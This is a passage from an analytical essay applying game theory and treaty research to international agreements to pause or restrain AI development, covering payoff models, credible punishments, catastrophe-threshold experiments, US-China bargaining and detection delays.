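Following the same treaties over time avoids part of this difficulty. Downs compared 14 agreements that began with wide membership, soft commitments and little enforcement with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The stricter agreements typically achieved significantly more, even after allowing for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the seven stricter agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent. An average over seven agreements could depend heavily on one or two, and governments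 may have started small where they expected others to join later. Still, the pattern suggests that a treaty can begin with few members and become broad without giving up its enforcement.

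## Is restraint in AI the same kind of game?

In the environmental models, a country cheats to avoid the cost of its own restraint. AI agreements may have different payoffs, because a government that breaks one may also want to get ahead of its rival, and it may be able to endanger everyone even if all the others comply.

### The value of a lead

Suppose that in the two-country example (*b* = 3, *c* = 4), a lead in AI is also worth 5 to the country that has it and costs the other country 5:

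| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −6, 8 |
| **A does not** | 8, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cheating now gains 6 instead of 1, and a country that is alone in showing restraint gets −6 instead of −1. Climate agreements have a mild version of this problem, because factories can move to countries without emissions limits. But a coal plant produces the same electricity whether or not rival countries have one, whereas a country leads in AI only if its rivals are behind.

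The advantage may also come all at once. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a nuclear weapon is worth almost nothing half-built but changes the balance of power once finished. AI research brings benefits along the way, but they expect the race for the most powerful systems to look more like the race for the first bomb than like a contest to build more ships. If so, a country that decides to cheat has little reason to cheat by a small amount.

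### A payoff table for a pause

Gan calculates what a pause is worth to each of two countries from how much they value survival and control over AI, what they spend, and how likely a catastrophe is. In the illustrative example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control is worth another 4. Each country spends 0.8 to develop AI or 0.2 to pause. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of both survival and control, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. The countries split control equally if they make the same choice. If one develops AI and the other never responds, the first gets full control.

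| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the running example, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. There is little reason to rely on the exact numbers, since Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

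The assumptions also guarantee that both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. A pause gives each country the same share of control as a race would, with less risk and at lower cost. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk and 0.6 from the money saved. Real governments might see it differently. A government that expected to win a race would not consider an equal split fair, and one that expected AI to make it rich would count the lost growth as a cost of pausing. If pausing cost more than 1.7 instead of 0.2, a country in this example would prefer the race even with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

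### When is the threat to resume racing credible?

A pause needs a response to cheating, and in Gan's model the response is to start racing again. This threat is credible because a country that discovers a secret advance gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait.

This depends on how dangerous the race is. Let *Y* be the value of survival, *Z* the value of full control, and *k* the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing. If *p*₁ is the risk when one country advances and *p*₂ the risk when both do, then with equal shares of control, resuming the race is worthwhile if

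(1 − *p*₂) × *Z*/2 > *k* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*.

The left side is the control the country wins back, multiplied by the chance that anyone survives. The right side is the extra spending plus the added risk to survival. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

If a race carried an 80 percent risk, the left side would fall to 0.4, which is less than the extra spending alone, so the country would do better to let its rival win. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threat stops being credible once the risk of a two-sided race exceeds about 53 percent.

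Gan also runs a high-risk scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. A pause is worth the most in this scenario, but at first nothing deters cheating, because the leading country would not respond to a breakout by racing even if it detected the breakout immediately. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the country's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, the agreement would need another deterrent, such as trade sanctions or a threat to sabotage the rival's data centres.

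A less dangerous race creates the opposite problem. In a scenario where the race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain less from cooperating and so will spend less on monitoring.

Barrett's limit on membership is also tightest where cooperation is worth most, but for a different reason. In his model, the countries meant to punish a defector would rather forgive it. Gan rules out forgiveness by assuming that a country that has started to advance cannot stop, so the injured country can only race or wait. If the two could agree to pause again, each would get 2.5 instead of 1.0, and renegotiation could again undermine the threat of punishment.

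### How beliefs change the game

Governments act on the risks they perceive, and different beliefs turn the same four outcomes into different games. The table keeps Gan's formulas and a 10 percent risk when both pause, and changes what a government believes about the other outcomes:

| What the government believes | Both pause | It advances alone | Both race | It waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
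| 20% risk if one advances, 40% if both do | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 40% risk if one or both advance | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20% risk if one advances, 80% if both do | 2.5 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 80% risk if one or both advance | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 20% risk if one or both advance, and it would win 90% of control in a race | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The first row is Gan's dilemma. In the second, a lone developer is as dangerous as two, so a government no longer wants to advance while its rival pauses. It would still rather race than be left behind, which makes this a coordination game. A government doesn't need the threat of punishment to pause, but pausing is the better choice only if its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too.

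The third row is a game of chicken. Each government wants to advance if the other will wait, and to wait if the other is sure to advance, so both have a reason to commit early and publicly to racing. In the fourth row, advancing is so dangerous that each government would pause whatever its rival did, even without a treaty.

The government in the last row prefers a race to a joint pause, a preference that Gan's assumptions exclude. It would join an agreement only if the terms gave it more than half of the control or something else of value. Confidence about winning is not enough to make a government prefer the race, because at a 40 percent risk even certain victory would be worth only 2.2, less than the pause.

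The two governments may hold different beliefs about the danger of AI. If one is frightened enough to pause whatever the other does, a more confident rival will take advantage by advancing. Warnings about AI that persuade only one side can therefore leave that side worse off, although the same warnings would end the race if both sides believed them.

People who write about AI policy already differ in this way. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect loss of control by default if developers soon build AI far more capable than people, so they prefer an internationally coordinated halt. They contrast it with a US national project to race for control of AI development worldwide, a strategy they trace to earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. They rate the risk of losing control as high in that project and low under a halt. Someone who thought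 the technical problem of keeping control was nearly solved could accept the rest of their analysis and choose the race. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown suggests that such preferences can also change.

### How much can one unrestrained developer undo?

Cuts in emissions add up, so in the example with 200 countries, a single free rider lowers everyone else's payoff only from 596 to 593. But restraint in AI might be worth much less if one developer refused to take part.

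How much partial restraint reduces the risk depends on how dangerous each developer is. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if unrestrained. The risk of catastrophe is 67 percent if none stop and 20 percent if four stop, so partial restraint achieves a great deal. If each has an 80 percent chance, stopping four lowers the risk only from nearly 100 percent to 80 percent.

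In the extreme case, a single unrestrained developer makes catastrophe certain, so restraint is worth nothing unless it is universal. A country then gains nothing by free riding, because its refusal to take part destroys the benefit for everyone, including itself. If all 200 countries in the example had to restrain themselves before any of them benefited, a country that dropped out would get 0 instead of 596. It would drop out only if it doubted the danger, doubted that the other countries would restrain themselves, or expected that it alone would survive and win.

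Gan's simulations fall between these extremes. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races on, the chance falls to 29 percent. Both figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

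Even a joint pause has this weakness, because the less careful country resumes development when the pause ends. A 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger and 79 percent if it does not. An agreement may therefore need to raise safety standards in the weakest programme as well as pause development. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower instead kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would be 47 percent.

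One-sided restraint can backfire. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leading country slows its developers whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. When the leader is considered alone, this lowers the risk from its AI from 75 to 65 percent. But the slowdown comes late in development, when the leader's systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up, so the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. In Barrett's yes-or-no model, by contrast, a country that restrains alone always makes the others better off.

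Whether a small country or company can undermine an agreement depends on what the agreement restricts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, study a proposal to build devices into AI chips that could prove how owners had used the chips. They think most policy goals would require some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide follow the rules. But secretly training a powerful model would take more chips than most actors could hide, while stealing a finished model might require tampering with only one device. A limit on training could therefore work even if some small actors stayed outside it, but a rule against spreading dangerous models could fail if even one copy were poorly guarded.

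### Racing at the expense of safety

The discussion so far has assumed that each country either pauses or advances. Governments can also choose how carefully to race, and the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have built several models of this choice.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Any increase in a state's safety reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

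The model also has a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably better performance wins. At a decisiveness of 4, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins 60 percent of the time, and at 8 it wins 69 percent. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the model's equations give

safety = 2/(decisiveness × enmity),

with a maximum of 1. The chance of a disaster is then:

| Enmity | Decisiveness of 4 | Decisiveness of 8 |
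|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

States that don't much mind losing take no risks and need no agreement. At an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, both states choose a safety level of 0.5 and each gets an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, but their payoffs would double to 0.5. But if one state chose full safety, the other could lower its safety to 0.8, win 69 percent of the time and get 0.55, leaving the first with 0.31. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with safety as the depth of restraint.

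Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states in such a race compete less if they learn they are far apart, and cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Openness reduces the risk overall except when the race is very decisive. As an example of the harm ignorance can do, they cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In their model, the race is also more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk.

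In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile, avoids risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state that is closer to the leader cuts corners to gamble on winning, and in that case the shared risk falls if it draws level. The model also gives a reason for caution about safety research. When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to deploy them, which cancels some of the benefit or even raises the total risk. In Gan's high-risk scenario, the same mechanism makes the threat to resume racing credible, because safety research makes racing less frightening for the country that responds to a breakout. It also makes racing less frightening for the country that is considering a breakout.

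Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that would stop the race. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian technology to countries that give up weapons. Cash would work less well, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, whereas shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard with no chance of catching up has nothing to offer, and one that has nearly caught up will not give up its chance of winning.

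### Does fear of catastrophe sustain restraint?

If every country knew exactly how far it could go before disaster, fear might restrain it as a punishment would. Barrett showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a known threshold can turn a climate dilemma into a coordination game, and he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested the idea.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip contributed gave every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

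When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was 15 each, at a cost of €6. If the other nine had contributed 135 between them, a student who gave nothing would save €6 but lose €15.75. Eighteen of the 20 groups avoided the loss. In half of these groups, the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, worth €0.15 to each student. In total, an expensive chip returned €0.20 to the student who paid €1 for it, although it was worth €2 to the group. Sixteen groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it. These groups contributed 79 chips on average, compared with about 153 when the threshold was known.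 About four in five students broke their pledges, whereas almost everyone had kept them when the threshold was known.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups in each:

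| Possible thresholds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 groups avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | No group avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 1 group had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the others had none |

Cooperation collapsed as the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The figures in the first and last rows match those of the earlier experiment, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows.

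Later experiments with repeated contributions found a less abrupt change. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave groups of six people ten rounds to contribute. With a known threshold of $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent contributed that much. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to within 10 percent of $120, and 70 percent of these contributed at least $120. With ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 30 to 70 percent was not statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

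Groups may fail to reach a known threshold if doing so is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report a larger experiment with 750 people. Every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64 percent did so when it required three-quarters. When the threshold was uncertain, 28 percent of groups contributed three-quarters.

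AI is closer to the uncertain versions of the game, because nobody can say how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it. If governments behave like the students, finding out where the danger begins will help more than agreeing on how terrible a catastrophe would be.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes AI difficult. All the players had the same information about the threshold, whereas governments disagree about whether there is one. The players also received no reward for crossing it. Even with a known threshold, both groups that failed in 2012 failed because one student contributed far less than promised, so a collective effort can also depend on its weakest member when it needs every contribution.

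A treaty could set an exact ceiling on the computing power used for training, as Finke assumes. This would make violations easier to define, but the ceiling would not mark a known threshold for disaster. A government that exceeded it by 10% would expect only a slightly greater chance of disaster, and perhaps a lead over its rival.

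## Does an agreement between two AI powers escape the trade-off?

In the environmental models, two countries can always sustain full restraint if they are patient enough. A prisoner's dilemma requires *c* to be larger than *b*, so the limit of 1 + *c*/*b* members is above 2.

### Why a pair has no reason to forgive

Suppose A and B follow Getting-Even and B cheats once. A gets *b* during B's penance and would get 2*b* − *c* by forgiving B. Since *c* is larger than *b*, A always does better by insisting on the penance. Because there are only two parties, A doesn't lose any other punisher's restraint by insisting.

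For a pair, Getting-Even deters cheating when δ ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*b*, or 1/3 in the running example. The threshold is the same for the grim threat, so a pair can choose a punishment that survives renegotiation without having to be more patient. B must also meet this threshold to accept its penance. Fujita and Takashima treat B's condition as always satisfied, but it holds only for sufficiently patient countries.

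The plan also passes the strong test. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, A gets 3 during the penance and 2 afterwards, while B gets −1 and then 2. Any plan that gave B more would give A less.

B could still offer to pay A for a pardon. A gets 3 from the penance and 2 from forgiving, so it would want at least 1, which is what B gained by cheating. B would pay up to 3, because a pardon raises its payoff from −1 to 2. If they settled on 2, the payment would deter B from cheating whenever δ is at least 1/2. A patient B would gain from cheating only if it could count on a pardon for little more than 1.

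The result is similar when depth can vary. For a pair, one period of penance supports the same depths as the grim threat, up to 2δ*b*/*a*, so they can reach their best depth of *b*/*a* if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 1/4 they can sustain half that depth, which gives them three-quarters of the gain from the best depth.

A pair also avoids the free-rider problem. If one of the two countries stays out of the treaty, the other has no partner and stops restraining itself, so the one that stayed out gets 0 instead of 2. In Barrett's version of the participation game, joining is the only equilibrium for a pair.

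### The same test with AI payoffs

In Gan's illustrative example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Gan treats these as final outcomes. If they were instead the payoffs in each period of a repeated game, Getting-Even would work as follows:

| Requirement | Comparison | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| The victim prefers punishing to forgiving | 3.2 against 2.5 | None |
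| The violator accepts its penance | Loses 0.4 now to gain 1.9 a period later | 0.21 |
| Neither country cheats | Gains 0.7 now but loses 1.9 a period later | 0.37 |

The grim threat needs a δ of only 0.32, so a credible punishment does require slightly more patience here. A longer penance would not help. Two periods would deter a country with a δ of 0.29, but a violator would accept them only if its δ were at least 0.46.

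These requirements are low. If a period is a year, a government with a δ of 0.37 values a payoff next year at little more than a third of the same payoff this year, and few governments are that impatient about national security.

The requirement rises with the value of being ahead. Suppose that a lead is worth an extra *L* to the country that has it and costs the other country the same amount. The condition for not cheating becomes

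δ ≥ (*c* − *b* + *L*)/(*b* + *L*).

In the running example, the lowest δ is 0.33 when there is no prize for leading, 0.75 when *L* is 5, and 0.96 when *L* is 50. The victim becomes even keener to punish, because the penance gives it a lead as well. When *L* is 5, the victim gets 8 from the penance and 2 from forgiving. Competition for a lead therefore makes forgiveness less of a danger but cheating harder to deter.

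### When the lead may be permanent

A repeated game assumes a next period in which to punish. Gan's own model has no such period if one country advances and its rival does not respond in time.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes this problem in power-sharing deals after civil wars, where the threat of retaliation may fail to protect the deal because the side that seizes power can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents.

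Penance carries the same danger for the violator, which must stand still while its rival advances. Suppose that whenever one country advances alone for a period, there is a chance *q* that its lead becomes permanent. From then on it gets 3.2 a period and the other gets 0.6. A very patient country that cheats can then expect an average payoff of

3.2*q* + (1 − *q*) × (0.6*q* + 2.5(1 − *q*)).

The first term is the chance that cheating wins the race outright. If it doesn't, the cheat does its penance, during which its rival may win. If neither has won by the end of the penance, both go back to pausing.

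| Chance that a lead is permanent | Average payoff from cheating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 3.20 | 2.50 |

A country gains by cheating once the chance of a permanent lead is above about 63 percent, however patient the countries are. The agreement can survive a fairly high chance below that level because a country that cheats might lose everything during its penance. But the calculation holds that chance constant, and a real government would choose when to cheat. If it had just made a discovery that its rival lacked, its chance of a permanent lead might be well above average.

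Gan's simulations suggest that some leads gained by breaking a pause would not last. If the follower advances in secret from the start of a 36-month pause, it overtakes the leader's frozen systems. But it then slows down, because it has nobody left to copy and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's speed. After the pause ends, the leader is still the first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This result depends on the leader keeping a large advantage in research, and on the follower being unable to use its temporary lead to stop the leader from restarting.

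An unequal pair might need different penances. A leader that stands still for a few months loses part of its lead, but a follower may lose its last chance of catching up, and so may refuse. The two could agree on a milder penalty, such as surrendering chips or money. In Gan's numbers, the victim gains 0.7 from the penance and the violator loses 1.9, so both would prefer a payment between these amounts to the penance. To deter cheating, the payment must be worth more than the 0.7 that the violator gained by cheating, even after discounting for the delay.

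### Agreeing on who gives up what

Two powers that could keep an agreement still have to settle on its terms, and they will want different ones. The country that is ahead might propose freezing each country's AI at its present level, while the other might want to catch up first.

Suppose a pause also settles each country's eventual share of control over AI, and that a race would leave the two with equal shares. With Gan's other numbers, each country would prefer even a small share under a pause to an equal share in a race. But a country with a small share has more reason to cheat, so not every division will hold. At a δ of 0.5, Getting-Even can sustain only divisions between 45–55 and 55–45. At 0.9, it can sustain anything between 35–65 and 65–35. More patient countries can therefore sustain a wider range of agreements, but they also have more possible divisions to negotiate over.

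Fearon builds a theory of international bargaining on this point. He argues that when states care more about the future, an agreement becomes easier to keep but can also become harder to reach. Political scientists had mostly held that such patience makes cooperation easier.

In his model, two states must choose between two agreements, one better for each of them. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both lose by going without an agreement in the meantime. Once one of them concedes, they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a grim threat. Patience affects the bargaining in two ways. A state that wins the better terms enjoys them for a long future, and one that cares about that future loses less by waiting for them. If the states do not settle at once, his formula for the expected delay amounts to

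*D*/(*r* × *W*),

where *D* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred agreement, *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *W* is what the two states together would gain each year if each compared its less favoured agreement with none. In Fearon's example, *D* is 1, *W* is 10 and *r* is 10 percent, so the expected delay is one year. If *r* were 1 percent, it would be ten years.

The same formula can be applied to the AI example. Suppose that one country demands the most favourable division it could get the other to keep, that the other country does the same, and that they race until one gives way:

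| Yearly δ | Divisions that hold | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45–55 to 55–45 | 2 months |
| 0.7 | 40–60 to 60–40 | 11 months |
| 0.9 | 35–65 to 65–35 | 5 years |

The example is artificial, but it shows how quickly delays can grow. A five-year delay would be a serious problem for an agreement on AI, because the race might end before the negotiations do.

Fearon qualifies this result because the states in his model can choose from only two agreements, while real negotiators can usually offer a compromise. In the standard bargaining models, two sides agree immediately if each knows what the other wants and they can divide the gains in any way. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, some models produce long delays even when compromises are available, because each state holds out to show that it can wait. Washington and Beijing are probably in this position, since neither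 can be sure how much the other fears losing control of AI.

In his model, states settle sooner when going without an agreement harms them more, which suggests that stronger evidence of danger would speed up the talks if both governments believed it. They also settle sooner when the agreement will matter for only a short time. A five-year pause therefore looks easier to negotiate than a permanent one, unless it determines who will be ahead afterwards.

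The main historical evidence is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both governments expected to face each other for decades, so the usual theory predicts that they would have worked hard to make arms control possible. They did not in the 1950s, partly because the Soviet government refused the inspections on its territory that monitoring required. But Fearon thinks disagreement over the terms was the larger obstacle. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

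Serious talks began in the 1960s on issues where each side could watch the other. After six years of talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the two governments settled in 1963 for a partial one, because either could easily detect a test in the atmosphere. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles, so cheating was no longer the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements. The negotiators argued mostly about which missiles to count and how many defensive systems each side could have.

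Bargaining can also fail because the balance of power is changing. A country that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The political scientist Dustin Tingley points out that the more the country likely to fall behind cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now. According to Fearon, two sides that merely want larger shares have a bargaining problem, which some compromise could solve, but if one side fears that the other will use any gains to threaten it later, there may be no acceptable division at all. A dispute over data centres is probably open to compromise, but one over who first builds systems that can do AI research may not be.

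### The same two countries in a climate model

One climate model divides the world into twelve regions, which can form an agreement and later renegotiate it. With one round of renegotiation, the only agreement that survives is between the United States and China. More frequent renegotiation allows larger groups in the early stages, because members can punish a region that leaves, but an agreement among all twelve is never stable.

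Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, use the same model but let members design payments to keep one another in the agreement. With these payments and a renegotiation after 20 years, all twelve regions can belong to the first agreement, and five can belong to the second, which covers the rest of the century. Together these agreements achieve 59 percent of what full cooperation would. A region that left the first agreement would face a worse one later, and regions that belong to both agreements share the gains from the second.

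The payments also suggest why the United States and China make good partners in an agreement. The United States benefits a lot from lower emissions, and China can cut them cheaply. The best agreement without renegotiation also includes India, Eastern Europe and several Asian economies. Under it, the United States pays the other members $663 billion over a century, including $452 billion to China.

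An agreement on AI would not have this advantage. Each country mainly wants the other to hold back, and there is no reason to think either would give up especially little by doing so itself. The climate result is therefore weak support for a bilateral AI agreement. It is more useful as a warning that an agreement between two countries can be stable and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Is AI a two-player game?

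By most measures, the United States and China lead at the frontier of AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts them far ahead of everyone else. Dror Poleg charted the computing power used to train the leading models in Epoch's database, and found in August 2026 that the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. The database covers only selected models, so it is a better guide to the frontier than to AI in general.

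The United States and China are far from equal in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent, which left about 10 percent for all other countries. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows a large American lead, with 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

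The gap in capability is much smaller. The website *US vs China* cites the Stanford report for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. In time, the gap may be about half a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan assumed the same lag in November 2026, though neither figure is a measurement. Test scores also cover only the models that companies allow others to test, and a government would want to know about the rest.

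Each side could cite these numbers as a reason to hold out for better terms. An American official could argue, as Dulles did, that China cannot match American computing power for long. A Chinese official could reply that China has nearly caught up despite having less computing power, and should wait until it can negotiate as an equal. A smaller gap would also leave each side less time to respond to a breakout.

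An agreement between two governments still has only two parties even though competing companies own much of the computing power, because each government can enforce the law against its own firms. According to Epoch AI, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The leading AI developers do not control most of the world's computing power, although Epoch AI expects their share to grow. Concentrated ownership should make enforcement easier, but it also gives a few firms a great deal of influence over what their government will offer. Fearon notes that states may find it hard to make new offers when they first have to win over interest groups at home.

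The chip supply gives at least one more government influence over an agreement. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Even without building frontier AI, Taiwan could help enforce limits on chips or undermine them. China's own chip industry could reduce this influence. Huawei supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI computing power.

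Other developers could eventually replace the two leaders. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with the present frontier, probably within a couple of years. They are less sure how long it would then take to build AI far more capable than people. Better methods could shorten the time. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), largely because its developers chose its training data carefully. OLMo is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and build on them. Every open-weight release by an American or Chinese developer before a pause would also give other countries a better starting point.

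How many countries matter also depends on how strict the agreement is. An agreement that stopped only the most expensive training runs would affect few developers outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for training a model. By their estimates, training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as many. About 1,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month at 40 percent of their top speed. Stanford HAI puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If countries other than the United States and China have 10 percent of it, they could do about 1,700 such runs at once, although American firms may own some of those chips.

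An agreement between two powers can therefore be deep despite Barrett's limit, as long as no other country could do what the agreement forbids. But the lower the ceiling, the more countries are capable of a forbidden training run. Once a third country's restraint is essential, the victims of a violation may again do better by forgiving it.

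## How do detection delays and growing compute limit the depth of AI restraint?

Two powers that escape Barrett's limit may still be unable to keep a deep agreement, because neither can punish a violation until it detects it. The conditions for a two-country agreement assume that each country learns at the end of every period what the other has done, but a secret training run might go undetected for much longer.

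### How a delay acts like impatience

Suppose that a violation stays hidden for *h* periods. The cheat gains in every one of them, and the punishment starts *h* periods after the violation instead of one. Under the grim threat, a pair complies if

δʰ ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*b*,

which is the earlier condition with δʰ in place of δ. In the model where depth varies, the greatest depth that a pair can sustain falls in the same way, from 2δ*b*/*a* to 2δʰ*b*/*a*. If violations take ten years to come to light, a government with a δ of 0.9 a year behaves as if its δ were 0.35, and the treaty can reach 70 percent of its best depth. With a delay of 20 years, it can reach 24 percent. Delays of up to six years do no harm in this example, because the best depth requires a δ of only 1/2.

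Large treaties of the kind Asheim and Holtsmark studied have less slack, so accounting as slow as Kyoto's would greatly reduce their depth.

Some violations never come to light. Harstad supposes that the others detect a violation with probability *q* and that cooperation then breaks down for *T* periods. His condition for compliance amounts to replacing δ with

*E*/(1 + *E*), where *E* = *q*(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

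*E* is the expected length of the punishment, with later periods counting for less. At δ = 0.9, the greatest depth as a share of the best depth is:

| Chance of detection | Breakdown lasts one period | Breakdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 62% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% |

A long punishment can make up for poor detection, but if the punishment is a breakdown that hurts everyone, the parties will want to cancel it.

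False alarms trigger punishments even when nobody cheats, so longer punishments make an agreement worth less. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2015) adds false alarms to a model of climate treaties. In the two-country example (*b* = 3, *c* = 4) with δ = 0.9, the paper's condition implies that a two-period breakdown deters cheating if the countries detect half of all violations and never raise a false alarm. If they also raise a false alarm in a quarter of the periods when both complied, the breakdown has to last six periods. They then spend so much time in breakdown that the agreement is worth slightly less than 1 a period to each of them, instead of 2.

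A climate treaty can survive a delay of several years because hidden emissions do only a little more damage each year. A hidden lead in AI might decide the contest. Aarne and Petrie give the agreement a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating then fails to pay if

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance that the cheat wins < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a country needs at least a 74 percent chance of winning before it will cheat. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep that chance close to 50 percent. But if winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough, which leaves little room for delay in detection. They add that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that allowing for this could make cheating somewhat more tempting.

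### The pause in Plan A

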